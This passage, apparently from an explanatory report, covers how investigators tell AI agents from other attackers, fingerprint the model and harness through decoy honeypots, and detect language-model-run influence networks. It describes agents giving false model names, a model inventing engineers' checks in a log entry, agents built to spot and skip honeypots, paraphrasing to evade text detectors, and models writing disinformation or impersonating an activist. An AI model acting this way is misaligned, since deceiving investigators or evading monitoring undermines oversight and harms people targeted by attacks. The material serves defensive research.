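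A second test helps enormously if its mistakes are independent, meaning that a bot that triggers the first test by accident is no more likely than any other to trigger the second. Each test multiplies the odds that an interaction comes from an agent by 990, which is the 99% of agents it catches divided by the 0.1% of others it flags. The odds start at one to a million. They rise to about one to a thousand after one positive result and to about even after two:

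| Tests that must all be positive | Agents flagged | Others flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.9 | 8,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, independent | 7.8 | 8 | 49% |
| Three, independent | 7.8 | 0.008 | 99.9% |
| Two, but half of the first test's false alarms also trigger the second | 7.8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The last row is the most worrying because signs of AI often overlap. For example, a single model's habits could have produced several of the signs in the 3AM commands. Adding Palisade's timing test to another test that misclassifies scripts as agents would be almost useless, since most scripts pass the timing test.

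Planted text flagged only eight of Palisade's 8.1 million interactions, so its false-positive rate was at most about one in a million, a thousandth of the imaginary test's 0.1%. But agents were about as rare as that, so the count alone can't show whether most of the eight were real agents, and investigators still have to read each flagged session.

The base rate also depends on whether researchers count interactions or attackers. A single bot can produce a very large number of interactions, and the ten most active addresses on Palisade's 2025 dashboard sent about 808,000 between them. Agents would look less rare if researchers counted attackers. They would look much less rare on a server that only an AI agent, or somebody looking for a model, has much reason to use.

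Several newer honeypots take advantage of this by posing as unprotected AI models. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught three operators using its decoys to power hacking tools, including Strix, one of the harnesses in the retail campaign that Gambit investigated. Poireault reports that Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and that these requests included the complete instructions for the agent with the 100,000-action limit. Attackers have to send a model their prompts to use it, so these decoys can capture the kind of evidence that AI companies would otherwise hold. They don't receive prompts from agents whose operators pay for a model or run their own.

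Other researchers also use planted text but look at more than speed. daily.dev summarises an experiment with a decoy website that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The requests came in uneven bursts. The visitor found fake passwords in the page's hidden comments, switched between several tools and changed its strategy partway through. A simple script wouldn't normally change strategy, but a person with a chatbot could have done all of this, since the requests averaged one every 20 seconds. Some traps built in 2026 also try to identify the model behind the visitor.

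### Malware that queries a model

In the dental clinic's botnet, the model and its prompts stayed on the attacker's side. Some malware instead contacts a model from the infected machine, which leaves the victim's investigators much more evidence. The malware has to contain its prompts or fetch them. If it uses a hosted model, it also needs an access key, and its requests have to cross the victim's network.

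LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025, sent prompts to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models. The prompts asked for Windows commands that would gather information about the infected computer and copy its documents, and LAMEHUG ran whatever came back. It sent the results to the attackers, not the model, so the model couldn't adjust its next command. The prompts make it unusually clear that a person decided what to steal and the model only worked out how to write the commands.

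The provider knows which account each access key belongs to, so keys can help identify the operator unless the operator stole them. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, found 284 Hugging Face keys in the LAMEHUG malware. With that many keys, the malware would keep working if Hugging Face cancelled a few, but investigators also have more accounts to examine.

PROMPTFLUX, the malware that prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite its code, also contained an access key. It saved the model's replies in a file on the infected computer. Google, which described the malware in November 2025, judged that it was still in development and found no sign that it could break into a victim's network. In one version, the author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code with the new. The prompts are therefore better evidence of the author's plans than of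 what the malware had done.

An attacker can avoid leaving such traces by using the model beforehand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, kept modifying it until it no longer was. Anthropic could see this in its own records, but a victim would receive only the finished program, which would not need a prompt or a key.

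Traffic to a model service is weaker evidence than either. Many companies' ordinary software now produces it, and some malware imitates it. The internet company Akamai describes a program that gives attackers remote control of a computer and disguises its command channel as requests to an AI service. Similarly, TrendAI thinks the operator of the dental clinic's botnet chose web addresses that would blend in with traffic to OpenAI-style services. A model was running that botnet, but the traffic that looked like AI was only the infected computers checking in. Conversely, malware that runs a model on the infected machine needn't contact an AI service.

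Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) concludes that proving AI use in an attack "remains operationally difficult" and notes that one of its cases was unusual because the attackers left their development framework on a device.

### PromptLock

Even a sample that contains a model's name and all its prompts can mislead investigators about intent. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The samples came from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for checking. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts that searched a computer for valuable files, copied them and encrypted them.

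Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built PromptLock for an academic paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. The paper describes a program that contains only plain-English instructions and has a model write the attack code on each machine. The code differed between runs, so a security product that recognised one script might miss another. The instructions are a better search target because they stayed the same.

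ESET was right about what PromptLock could do. It had also said that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had not seen it used in a real attack. But ESET could not tell from the file why somebody had written it. The prompts asked for a ransom note, but a researcher who wants to show that a model will write one has to make the same request, so the request was not the strong evidence of criminal intent that it would be in most investigations.

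A ransom address that the operator doesn't control suggests a prototype rather than a criminal's tool, but it doesn't rule out a real attack. The Bitcoin address in PromptLock's prompts looks like a placeholder. It appears to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, so a ransom would never have reached PromptLock's developers. JADEPUFFER's first ransom note also contained an address that its operator probably didn't control, yet Sysdig watched that agent send commands to delete a company's databases.

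Evidence from outside the program, such as a break-in or a ransom negotiation, would have been more useful. ESET had found no victims. A file's presence on VirusTotal shows only that someone uploaded it, and security researchers upload files there every day.

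## Honeypots that identify the model behind an attack

PromptLock's files contained the name of the model it used. An agent that attacks over a network usually doesn't leave its model's name behind, because the model stays on the attacker's side. Unit 42 could identify DeepSeek and Hermes Agent only because the attacker had exposed the session logs by mistake. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to identify both the model and the harness using only what an agent does on its victim's systems, which researchers call fingerprinting.

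A model is much easier to fingerprint if it will answer questions. LLMmap, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, sends a chatbot eight prepared questions and recognises the model from its replies. A defender can't question the attacker's model, but can decide in advance what the agent will find on their systems.

### A decoy that requires written answers

Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that hold something an attacker wants and release it only in exchange for revealing information. They call these shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced "shibboleth".

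One decoy imitates a server that stores access keys and database passwords for electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To open a session, the caller has to state which model it is running. To get the keys, it then has to write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note, as a company might require before a change to a live system. In a run on an earlier version, the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote that engineers had tested the database connection and checked the access rights, although there were no engineers. Fingerprinting depends only on how the model words the text, so the text doesn't have to be true.

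Requiring agents to name their model before they can connect avoids a weakness of the 2024 honeypot by Reworr and Volkov, which relied on planted instructions that newer models ignore. Pasquini and colleagues compared the two approaches using five models. When the server required a model name to connect, the agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs. When planted text told them to report it, they did so in none of 30 runs and recognised the text as a prompt injection.

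Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the approaches is not entirely clear-cut. A required field contains no instruction addressed to the model, but it is also meant to make the agent reveal something its operator may want to hide.

### How much one answer reveals

Some requests for input distinguish attackers better than others. Nearly every attacker might try "admin" as a username, but a paragraph explaining why the caller needs access could vary a great deal. Pasquini and colleagues measure this as a request's discriminative power, a number from 0 to 1. They call a model together with its harness a configuration, and discriminative power is the average difference between the inputs that two configurations supply, taken over all pairs.

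Total variation distance measures how much the two configurations differ in the inputs they supply. It is calculated by taking the gap between how often the two configurations supply each possible input, adding up the gaps, and halving the total. The distance is 0 if both supply each input equally often, and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

Suppose there are three configurations, A, B and C, and a decoy with two fields:

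| Field | Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | "admin" | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Username | "root" | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Reason for access | Opens with a date | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Reason for access | Opens with a ticket number | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Reason for access | Opens with a verb | 10% | 10% | 70% |

For the username field, A and B differ by 10 percentage points on each input, so their distance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. The distance between B and C is also 0.1, and the distance between A and C is 0. The field's discriminative power is the average of the three distances, 0.07. For the reason field, the distances are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so its discriminative power is 0.67.

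If an attacker is equally likely to be A or B, the best possible guess is right 55% of the time after seeing one username and 85% of the time after seeing one reason.

However, an average doesn't show which pairs a field fails to separate. A field that always separates C from A and B but never separates A from B would also score 0.67. If A and B ran models from different companies, investigators would still not know which company to contact.

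Nobody can calculate the true discriminative power of a real decoy, because that would require knowing how often each configuration would send each possible input. Pasquini and colleagues therefore had AI agents design each decoy, simulate attacks on it and revise it. One agent judged each version by trying to sort the attack records by model without seeing the labels. The simulated attackers came from the 15 models that the researchers later used to test the decoys, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be for models not used in the design.

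### The names agents give

The simplest evidence is the model name the agent supplies, which Pasquini and colleagues call a declaration. Agents often supply more than one name. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models, and the server refused all six. It then gave its own name, followed by that of another older model.

Across the three decoys that required a name, agents gave at least one name in 95% of runs and at least one false name in 32%. Nearly all the false names were placeholders, company names with no model, or the names of retired models. On the MCP server, 13 of the 15 models identified themselves as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, perhaps because that name is common in their training data.

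The researchers listed common false names and took the first valid name an agent gave that wasn't on the list. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they accepted the first name given. An investigator who finds a model's name in a server log should therefore be cautious, especially if the model is old. The list needs regular updating, and using it could mean rejecting a correct name when an attacker runs an old model on private hardware.

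### Matching the writing style

If the agent gives no usable name, its writing may still identify the model. The method is simple:

1. Collect the free text that the agent wrote, leaving out identifiers and other fixed values.
2. Break the words into overlapping fragments of two to five characters and count them, giving more weight to fragments that are rare across the collection.
3. Average the results over all the agent's texts to get its fingerprint, a long list of numbers.
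4. Subtract the average of all the known fingerprints, which removes what the models have in common.
5. Compare the result with a stored template for each known model and choose the most similar.

A model's template is the average fingerprint from several of its simulated attacks. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the relative sizes of the numbers in each fingerprint, so the length of an agent's text doesn't in itself affect the score. One model might tend to write "rollback plan in place" where another writes "changes can be reverted", and such differences accumulate over several paragraphs.

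More complicated methods did no better on known models and did worse on new ones. Adding a newly released model takes only a few simulated attacks and no retraining.

### Traces of the harness

The harness has little effect on what a model writes, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for signs of how the harness runs commands. They tested three of these signs with a separate decoy that imitates a system for updating a fleet of servers.

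Some harnesses hide part of any password or access key before the model sees it. An agent that finds a key on the decoy may then try to log in with the shortened version, and the way it was shortened narrows down which harness the agent is using. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run. To measure this, the decoy answers one request very slowly and records when the caller gives up or starts doing something else. Finally, when a model asks for several actions at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one at a time, so the requests reach the decoy either overlapping or in sequence.

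The researchers read the source code of about twenty harnesses to write rules for interpreting these signs. Each sign rules out some candidates. A sign is weaker evidence when the model could have caused it, for example by setting its own time limit.

### How well it worked

For the tests of model identification, Pasquini and colleagues used 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. They gave each agent a fresh machine and one of seven types of task, such as finding weaknesses, collecting passwords, copying data or getting in without being noticed. Each task came in five wordings. The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model:

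| Decoy | Declaration alone | Style alone | Style, new type of task | Style, new harness | Declaration and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 36% | 41% | 90–91% |
| Change desk, where agents request approval | 90% | 54% | 54% | 51% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | – | – | – | – |

The two "new" columns show results on one type of task or one harness that the researchers left out of the templates. The combined accuracy barely changed, largely because declarations don't depend on templates.

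The combined figure of 90 to 92% mostly reflects how readily these agents name themselves, since style added only two or three percentage points. An investigator who relied on style alone would name the right model about half the time, compared with 7% for random guessing among the 15 models. A shortlist would be more useful, because the right model was among the top three candidates in 67% of runs on the MCP server and 78% on the change desk. Accuracy ranged from 21% for GLM-5.3 to 81% for Grok 4.6.

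In a smaller test with six models and one type of task, telling the agents to give a false name cut the accuracy of their declarations from 95% to 8%. Style alone still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction.

The harness rules were right in 92% of runs across four harnesses, the fourth being Anthropic's Claude Code. The signs were conclusive in 44% of runs, and in those the rules were always right. Most of the other correct results relied on signs that the model could also have caused. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the design, which is that Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, a model they ran in no other harness. Some of the signs credited to Claude Code may therefore have come from the model.

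### Trace and other methods

Trace, a system by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, identifies an agent's model family from the shell commands it runs after getting into a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the identification was correct in 98% of sessions.

Trace got this seemingly better result on an easier test than the one that produced the 92%. It chose among seven models, and its training and test sessions all came from one hacking exercise with the same task throughout. Each family had only one model, so the test can't show whether Trace recognises behaviour shared across a family or just those seven models. The *Say Shibboleth* experiments included closely related models, such as two versions of DeepSeek V4, and tested unfamiliar tasks. Trace also doesn't try to identify the harness.

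Trace has the advantage of needing only a record of commands, which ordinary victims sometimes have too. An agent has no reason to write a risk assessment on a real server, but it nearly always has to run commands. Testing Trace on records like those from the 3AM attack would be useful, although it might struggle if a person chose some of the commands.

Websites can also record agents' network connections, web requests and browser actions, as Kang, Jeong and colleagues did in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). They ran three open-source agents on the same model, so any differences between those agents had to come from the software around the model. This is a cleaner design than the Claude Code comparison, but the agents did only harmless tasks on a test website.

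### People, unknown models and short visits

All the attackers in the *Say Shibboleth* experiments were AI agents, so the results can't show how often the method would mistake a person for one. The style matcher has no category for people, so it would attribute a log entry that a person typed by hand to the model whose writing was most similar. If the person had a chatbot write the entry, the matcher might correctly name the chatbot's model, but that wouldn't show that the model was choosing the steps of the attack.

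Signs of the harness are more useful here. If an access key is shortened the way a particular harness shortens keys, that harness was probably involved, though a person could have copied the shortened key from its screen. This evidence might have helped in the 3AM case, where Bitdefender couldn't tell whether a harness or a person was passing on the model's commands.

*FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with human users as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. But an attacker who sends requests directly to a server doesn't scroll or move a mouse. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues avoid having to tell agents from people by assuming that the website has already identified its visitor as automated.

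Unknown models cause a similar difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues define a test in which the system must either name a known agent or report that it doesn't recognise the visitor. Pasquini and colleagues also call their matcher "open-set", but they mean that new models are easy to add. The matcher they describe always chooses the nearest template, so it would give an unfamiliar model the name of a familiar one. A minimum similarity score could fix this, but it would leave more attacks unidentified.

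In a small trial on the internet, one visitor to the researchers' decoys declared itself to be DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the researchers had tested. They could not check this claim because, outside the laboratory, they had no record of the visitor's true configuration.

Even for known models, how far to trust a match depends on the base rate, which is the share of attackers who use that model. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 14 models. If 2% of attackers use a model, only 72% of the attacks the system attributes to it will actually come from it. If 60% use it, more than 99% will.

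Short visits leave less to analyse, and three of the six errors in the harness test came from sessions of only four to six requests. The researchers' agents also had just one target, so they had good reason to keep working through its forms. An agent with thousands of targets, like the one in Unit 42's case, might leave as soon as a server required a risk assessment.

### Agents that recognise decoys

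The method also depends on agents not realising that a service is a decoy. In the comparison with planted instructions, no agent treated the required model name as hostile during the attack, though two of the nine agents interviewed afterwards said it was suspicious. These figures exclude the 20 of 60 runs in which agents had discovered that the laboratory machine's name contained the word "trap".

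AI agents identify honeypots much more often when their prompt explains the known signs of one. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested three models against well-known open-source honeypots. The explanation raised the share of honeypots the agents identified from 19% to 97%, and agents given it mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Agents came across the signs about equally often with or without the explanation, so the difference lay in knowing what the signs meant.

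The 97% figure applies to honeypots with published weaknesses, so agents may not recognise a new decoy as reliably. But Pasquini and colleagues have published their code, so their decoys may also become familiar. They expect any deception to lose its value with use, which is one reason they automated the design of new ones.

Attackers can also design agents to avoid machines that look like honeypots. The agents in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) score each machine on how genuine it looks and skip those that score too low. They check again after getting in, and abandon a machine that no longer seems real. If careful operators adopt this approach, honeypots will mostly record attacks by less careful operators, and a count of the models caught will be a poor guide to the models attackers use.

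Agents may also bypass a decoy without recognising it as one. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an agent found a real access key that a server was leaking, used it to copy the protected records and never touched the decoys nearby. This happened in both sessions that had decoys, but two sessions are far too few to estimate a rate. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, a smaller model used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions. A decoy is therefore much more likely to work if it sits where the agent has to look.

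An agent that recognises one decoy can still fall for another. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used, against web applications with fake secrets planted in them. In 30 of 110 valid runs, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine. In five of those, it called something else a decoy in the same report. In one, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked password was fake, then reported a planted key from the same file as real.

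### Decoys that delay agents

Other decoys are meant to keep an agent busy and away from the real system. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed several in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), including loops that trap an agent in repeated work. Capable agents increasingly get past decoys that never change, so newer designs respond to what the agent does.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a honeypot that uses a small language model to invent files, passwords and database records as an attacking agent explores. In tests on 15 web applications with four attacking models, 49.9% of the agents' actions went to the decoys, and no agent broke into a real application in three attempts. When agents claimed success, 89.5% of their reports relied on evidence from the decoy.

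Roh and colleagues instead send a suspected attacker to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 applications without this defence and none in 31 valid runs with it. In 14 of those 31 runs, its attack still worked on the copy, so the defence depended on spotting the attacker early enough. Detection took a median of six requests and about 27 seconds on these applications.

None of these systems is designed to identify the model, but they could help because an agent that stays longer leaves more commands and text to analyse. An isolated copy would also let investigators watch an attack succeed without anyone losing data.

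AgentTrap comes closer to identifying the operator. It gives an agent fake signs of progress, then persuades it to submit the key it uses to pay for its own model. This worked in 9 of 48 test runs (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026, *AgentTrap*). Like the keys in the LAMEHUG malware, a submitted key could lead to an account, which would be far more useful than the model's name.

All nine successes came from only two of the eight attack tools, both running DeepSeek models. In three of the other tools, the Claude models identified the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. The defence reduced the attacks' success rate only modestly, from 95.8% of runs to 79.2%. Extracting an attacker's credentials may also raise legal questions that recording a visit does not.

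### What a model's name says about the operator

Identifying the model behind an attack can help investigators work out which company to contact. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, give this as a reason to identify the models behind scam chatbots. Investigators have few companies to contact if only the developer and a few cloud companies offer the model, but an open-weight model could have been running at any of many hosting companies or on the attacker's own computer.

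The exact text that an agent writes for a decoy may be more useful than its style for identifying the model. An invented log entry of several sentences is probably unique, so providers could search their records for it, as they could have done with the 3AM attacker's commands. Investigators could use the style to decide which providers to ask first, and even a shortlist of three models could save time.

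Without an account, investigators can learn very little about the operator from the model's name, as with traces of a public harness. An attacker who uses a Chinese or American model isn't necessarily from that country. White and colleagues also look for chatbots that run exactly the same hidden instructions. Two scams that share a long, unusual set of instructions are more likely to have a common operator than two that share only a model, although operators can copy or buy instructions.

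An agent's habits can mislead investigators too. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), researchers gave agents profiles of known hacking groups and told them to copy those groups' methods. An investigator might correctly identify the model and still blame the wrong group, because the agent was prompted to imitate that group.

Fingerprinting is even weaker evidence of whether anybody intended the attack. Pasquini and colleagues told all their agents to attack, so their experiments don't show what a harmless agent would do if it came across the same decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent already had the correct key for its work, but it read the page with the fake key, used that one instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of bait as a strong warning but not as proof, and blocking the visitor in a way that is easy to undo. The block in this case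 lasted 15 minutes.

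## Disinformation networks run by language models

Fingerprinting works best when an agent writes several paragraphs to a server the defender controls, but the fake accounts in an influence operation post on platforms the defender doesn't control, often a sentence at a time. A single comment rarely shows who or what is behind it, so investigators look for signs that supposedly unconnected accounts are linked.

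### How investigators find a network

The most dependable signs are technical. Accounts supposedly run by strangers may log in from one device, and supposedly independent newspaper websites may share a server. Investigators also look for synchronised posting, repeated text and odd account histories. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network aimed at Hungary's election that used dormant Facebook pages, some months old and filled with ordinary news. The operators renamed all the pages at once just before the campaign began.

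A language model can easily avoid repeated text by writing a different message for every account. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that AI has eroded the repetitive patterns that exposed older bot farms. This is more true of wording than of timing. If a model writes 300 different comments and a script posts them all within a minute, the burst still connects the accounts. Meta saw a similar pattern in a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, where a model wrote unique articles for the network's fake news sites but one group of accounts posted identical messages in quick succession.

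The burst of posts disappears only if somebody staggers them or lets a model decide when each account posts, likes or replies. Software can also give accounts a believable past. Anthropic found a Turkish company using Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts that behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign. Searches for stolen pictures don't catch AI-generated profile photos.

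As in hacking cases, infrastructure changes least, because the accounts still need devices, phone numbers and internet connections. The AI provider may also see clues that the platform can't. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign against American data centres in which the campaign's operators asked for posts in English and Chinese but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

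### Seventy news sites with one operator

Some of the fullest evidence published in 2026 concerns GTG-54002, an operation Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Much of the documented activity dates from 2025. The network had about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

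The sites' domains were registered from France within a ten-week period, and all the sites ran on shared hosting linked to one operator account. Most of the fake X accounts dated from June and July 2025. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes of each other. Claude had adjusted the tone for different regions, but the shared story and timing still exposed the network.

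Claude wrote articles and gave real news stories a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The operators set the audience and the angle, and their prompts specified the format, length and number of links. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that Claude chose the campaign's targets or controlled the commenting accounts.

It is also unclear who wanted the campaign. Anthropic suspects a customer with a stake in the DRC conflict, partly because the network's early followers were mostly fake accounts tied to the country. But only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about the DRC, and Anthropic could not confirm any customer.

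The network reached few real people. Anthropic put it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. In this case, Category Two meant that the material appeared on several platforms but didn't spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

### Models that choose how accounts behave

Claude had a larger role in an influence service that Anthropic described in its March 2025 threat report. The service ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, based on the persona's political outlook. It also wrote any comments. People chose the clients' positions and built the software that presented each post to Claude.

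A like looks the same whether a person or a model chose it, so the platforms' records alone could hardly have revealed this arrangement, but Anthropic could see it in the prompts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. The number of interactions measures how active the personas were and doesn't show how many people they persuaded.

In 2026, Meta found a network with similar automation that was run from Israel, probably for paying clients. It removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators created news brands and activist groups for audiences in eight countries, and automated accounts used an AI company's service to write comments that suited each post. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, though follower counts can include other fake accounts. Meta doesn't say whether the model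 also chose which posts to comment on.

Anonymous US officials have made stronger claims. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that agents built on Chinese open-weight models handled every stage of several campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The officials said that an Iranian campaign of this kind had gained nearly 80,000 followers by posing as ordinary Americans.

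This is probably the network that Meta removed in the first half of 2026, since both had about the same number of followers, posted anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists and politicians. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) calls it an AI operation, but Meta says only that AI generated some of the content. The network had 35 accounts, which a few people could run by hand. The officials may have had evidence from the operators' own systems, but the public evidence doesn't show that agents ran this campaign.

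Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Israeli company IntelEye, said that the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents using a DeepSeek model, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, which Sellek said was not very successful. A US official had said that the agents created the accounts themselves, but if IntelEye bought them, the agents did not handle every stage of the operation.

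Sellek called the project defensive research. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with an experiment, but LKM's network also took opposing sides for commercial reasons. Whatever the project's purpose, real users were arguing with the accounts shortly before an election.

A model can also take over an identity that people already trust. Anthropic found a group linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement using Claude to impersonate a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn their style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. A contact could check with the activist through another channel whether the messages were real, but looking for clusters of new accounts wouldn't help. People still supervised the wider operation, and a committee approved content.

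### The fox8 botnet

Investigators could once find AI-written accounts more easily. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 accounts on Twitter, now X. The researchers searched for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used to begin refusals. Many results came from real people quoting the chatbot, but others came from accounts that had apparently posted a refusal by accident. A group of these accounts promoted the same few suspicious websites.

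ChatGPT appears to have written the fox8 accounts' posts and replies. The operators presumably chose what to promote, which was mostly cryptocurrency. The researchers couldn't see whether a script or a model chose which posts to answer. The accounts had an average of 74 followers and often interacted with one another. They also filled the replies, shares and likes on the X account of one of the websites.

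The operators could have avoided detection by discarding any reply that contained the telltale phrase. A search for refusals therefore finds careless operators but is little help in estimating how many careful ones there are. In tests, software that detects AI-written text could not reliably distinguish fox8's accounts from human ones.

### How well AI-text detectors work

Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. An AI company can also build a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into its model's writing, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

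Short posts are hard to classify because a few unusual words can change the result. Suppose a detector scores each word by how surprising it is, and that human writing averages 4 points per word and AI writing averages 3, both with a standard deviation of 3. If the detector labels any text averaging below 3.5 as AI-written, it will misclassify about 20% of 25-word posts but only 0.04% of 400-word articles. These rates assume that the words' scores are independent, which they aren't in real writing, so length helps less than this example suggests.

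Error rates on real posts are hard to measure because nobody knows for certain who wrote them, but posts from before ChatGPT allow a rough estimate. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a detector to posts from January 2022. It flagged 1.3% on Reddit, 1.8% on Medium and 2.1% on Quora, and most of these were probably false positives. In October 2024 it flagged more than a third of posts on Medium and Quora but only 2.5% on Reddit, so about half of the Reddit posts flagged that month may have been written by humans. At a false positive rate of 2%, a platform would wrongly flag 20,000 of every million human posts.

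Operators can also make their text harder to detect. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated about half a million social media posts on controversial topics. Detection worked well when the detectors had access to the models that wrote the posts, but much less well when the attacker had fine-tuned a model on real posts and kept it private.

Editing can also make AI-written text much harder to detect. In an older test on longer passages, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues had a second model reword AI-written text. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector DetectGPT caught 70% of the original passages but less than 5% of the reworded ones. Several operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases told Claude to remove the usual signs of AI writing.

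The Regulatory Review concludes that detection tools are increasingly inadequate, citing a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism more than half the time. But software may detect text that fools readers, so detection tools need to be tested separately.

### Machine-written posts and machine-run campaigns

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only that a model wrote the words. Anthropic found one person in Kenya producing political tweets in batches of 50. This person supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and often a draft, then asked Claude to make the tweets sound spontaneous. A detector might correctly flag every tweet without revealing that a person was running the campaign.

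A disinformation campaign can be automated without the language model being autonomous. An operator in Bangladesh used a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Another program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operation needed little supervision, but its steps came from the operator's scripts, and Claude didn't decide what to do with the false stories it wrote.

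Searching for AI-written text can miss autonomous agents. An agent that only likes posts and shares genuine news articles leaves no such text to find, even if it chooses every action.

A Russian operation in Latin America shows how little the published text may reveal about AI's role. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes a fake research centre whose operators used ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mainly to write internal reports for a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A text detector would have correctly classified that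 research as human-written, but this would have been no reason to trust the centre.

### Looking for coordination

The main alternative is to look for accounts that behave too much alike, regardless of who wrote their posts. Investigators list the links each account shares, or the posts it likes and replies to, then measure the overlap between every pair of accounts. They connect the pairs whose overlap is too large to be chance and look for clusters.

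The threshold matters because there are so many pairs. Suppose 10,000 unconnected accounts each share 20 links, chosen at random from 10,000. That makes about 50 million pairs, some of which will overlap by accident:

| Links in common | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 2 | 35,000 |
| At least 3 | 380 |
| At least 4 | 3 |
| At least 5 | 0.01 |

Millions of people may share the same big story, so five links in common are weaker evidence that two accounts are coordinated than they would be if people chose links at random. Investigators therefore give more weight to obscure links and to accounts that share them within minutes of each other. Party members and music fans also coordinate openly, so a cluster of coordinated accounts is evidence of an influence operation only if there is also some sign of deception, such as false identities.

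The researchers found fox8 through its refusal messages, but its accounts interacted with one another so routinely that a search for clusters might also have found them. Meta's results support this approach more directly. Every influence network that Meta described in August 2026 used generative AI in some way, and the company says it identified them through behaviour, technical indicators and connections between accounts. Meta doesn't say how many innocent users these methods flag, and its report can't include the networks they miss.

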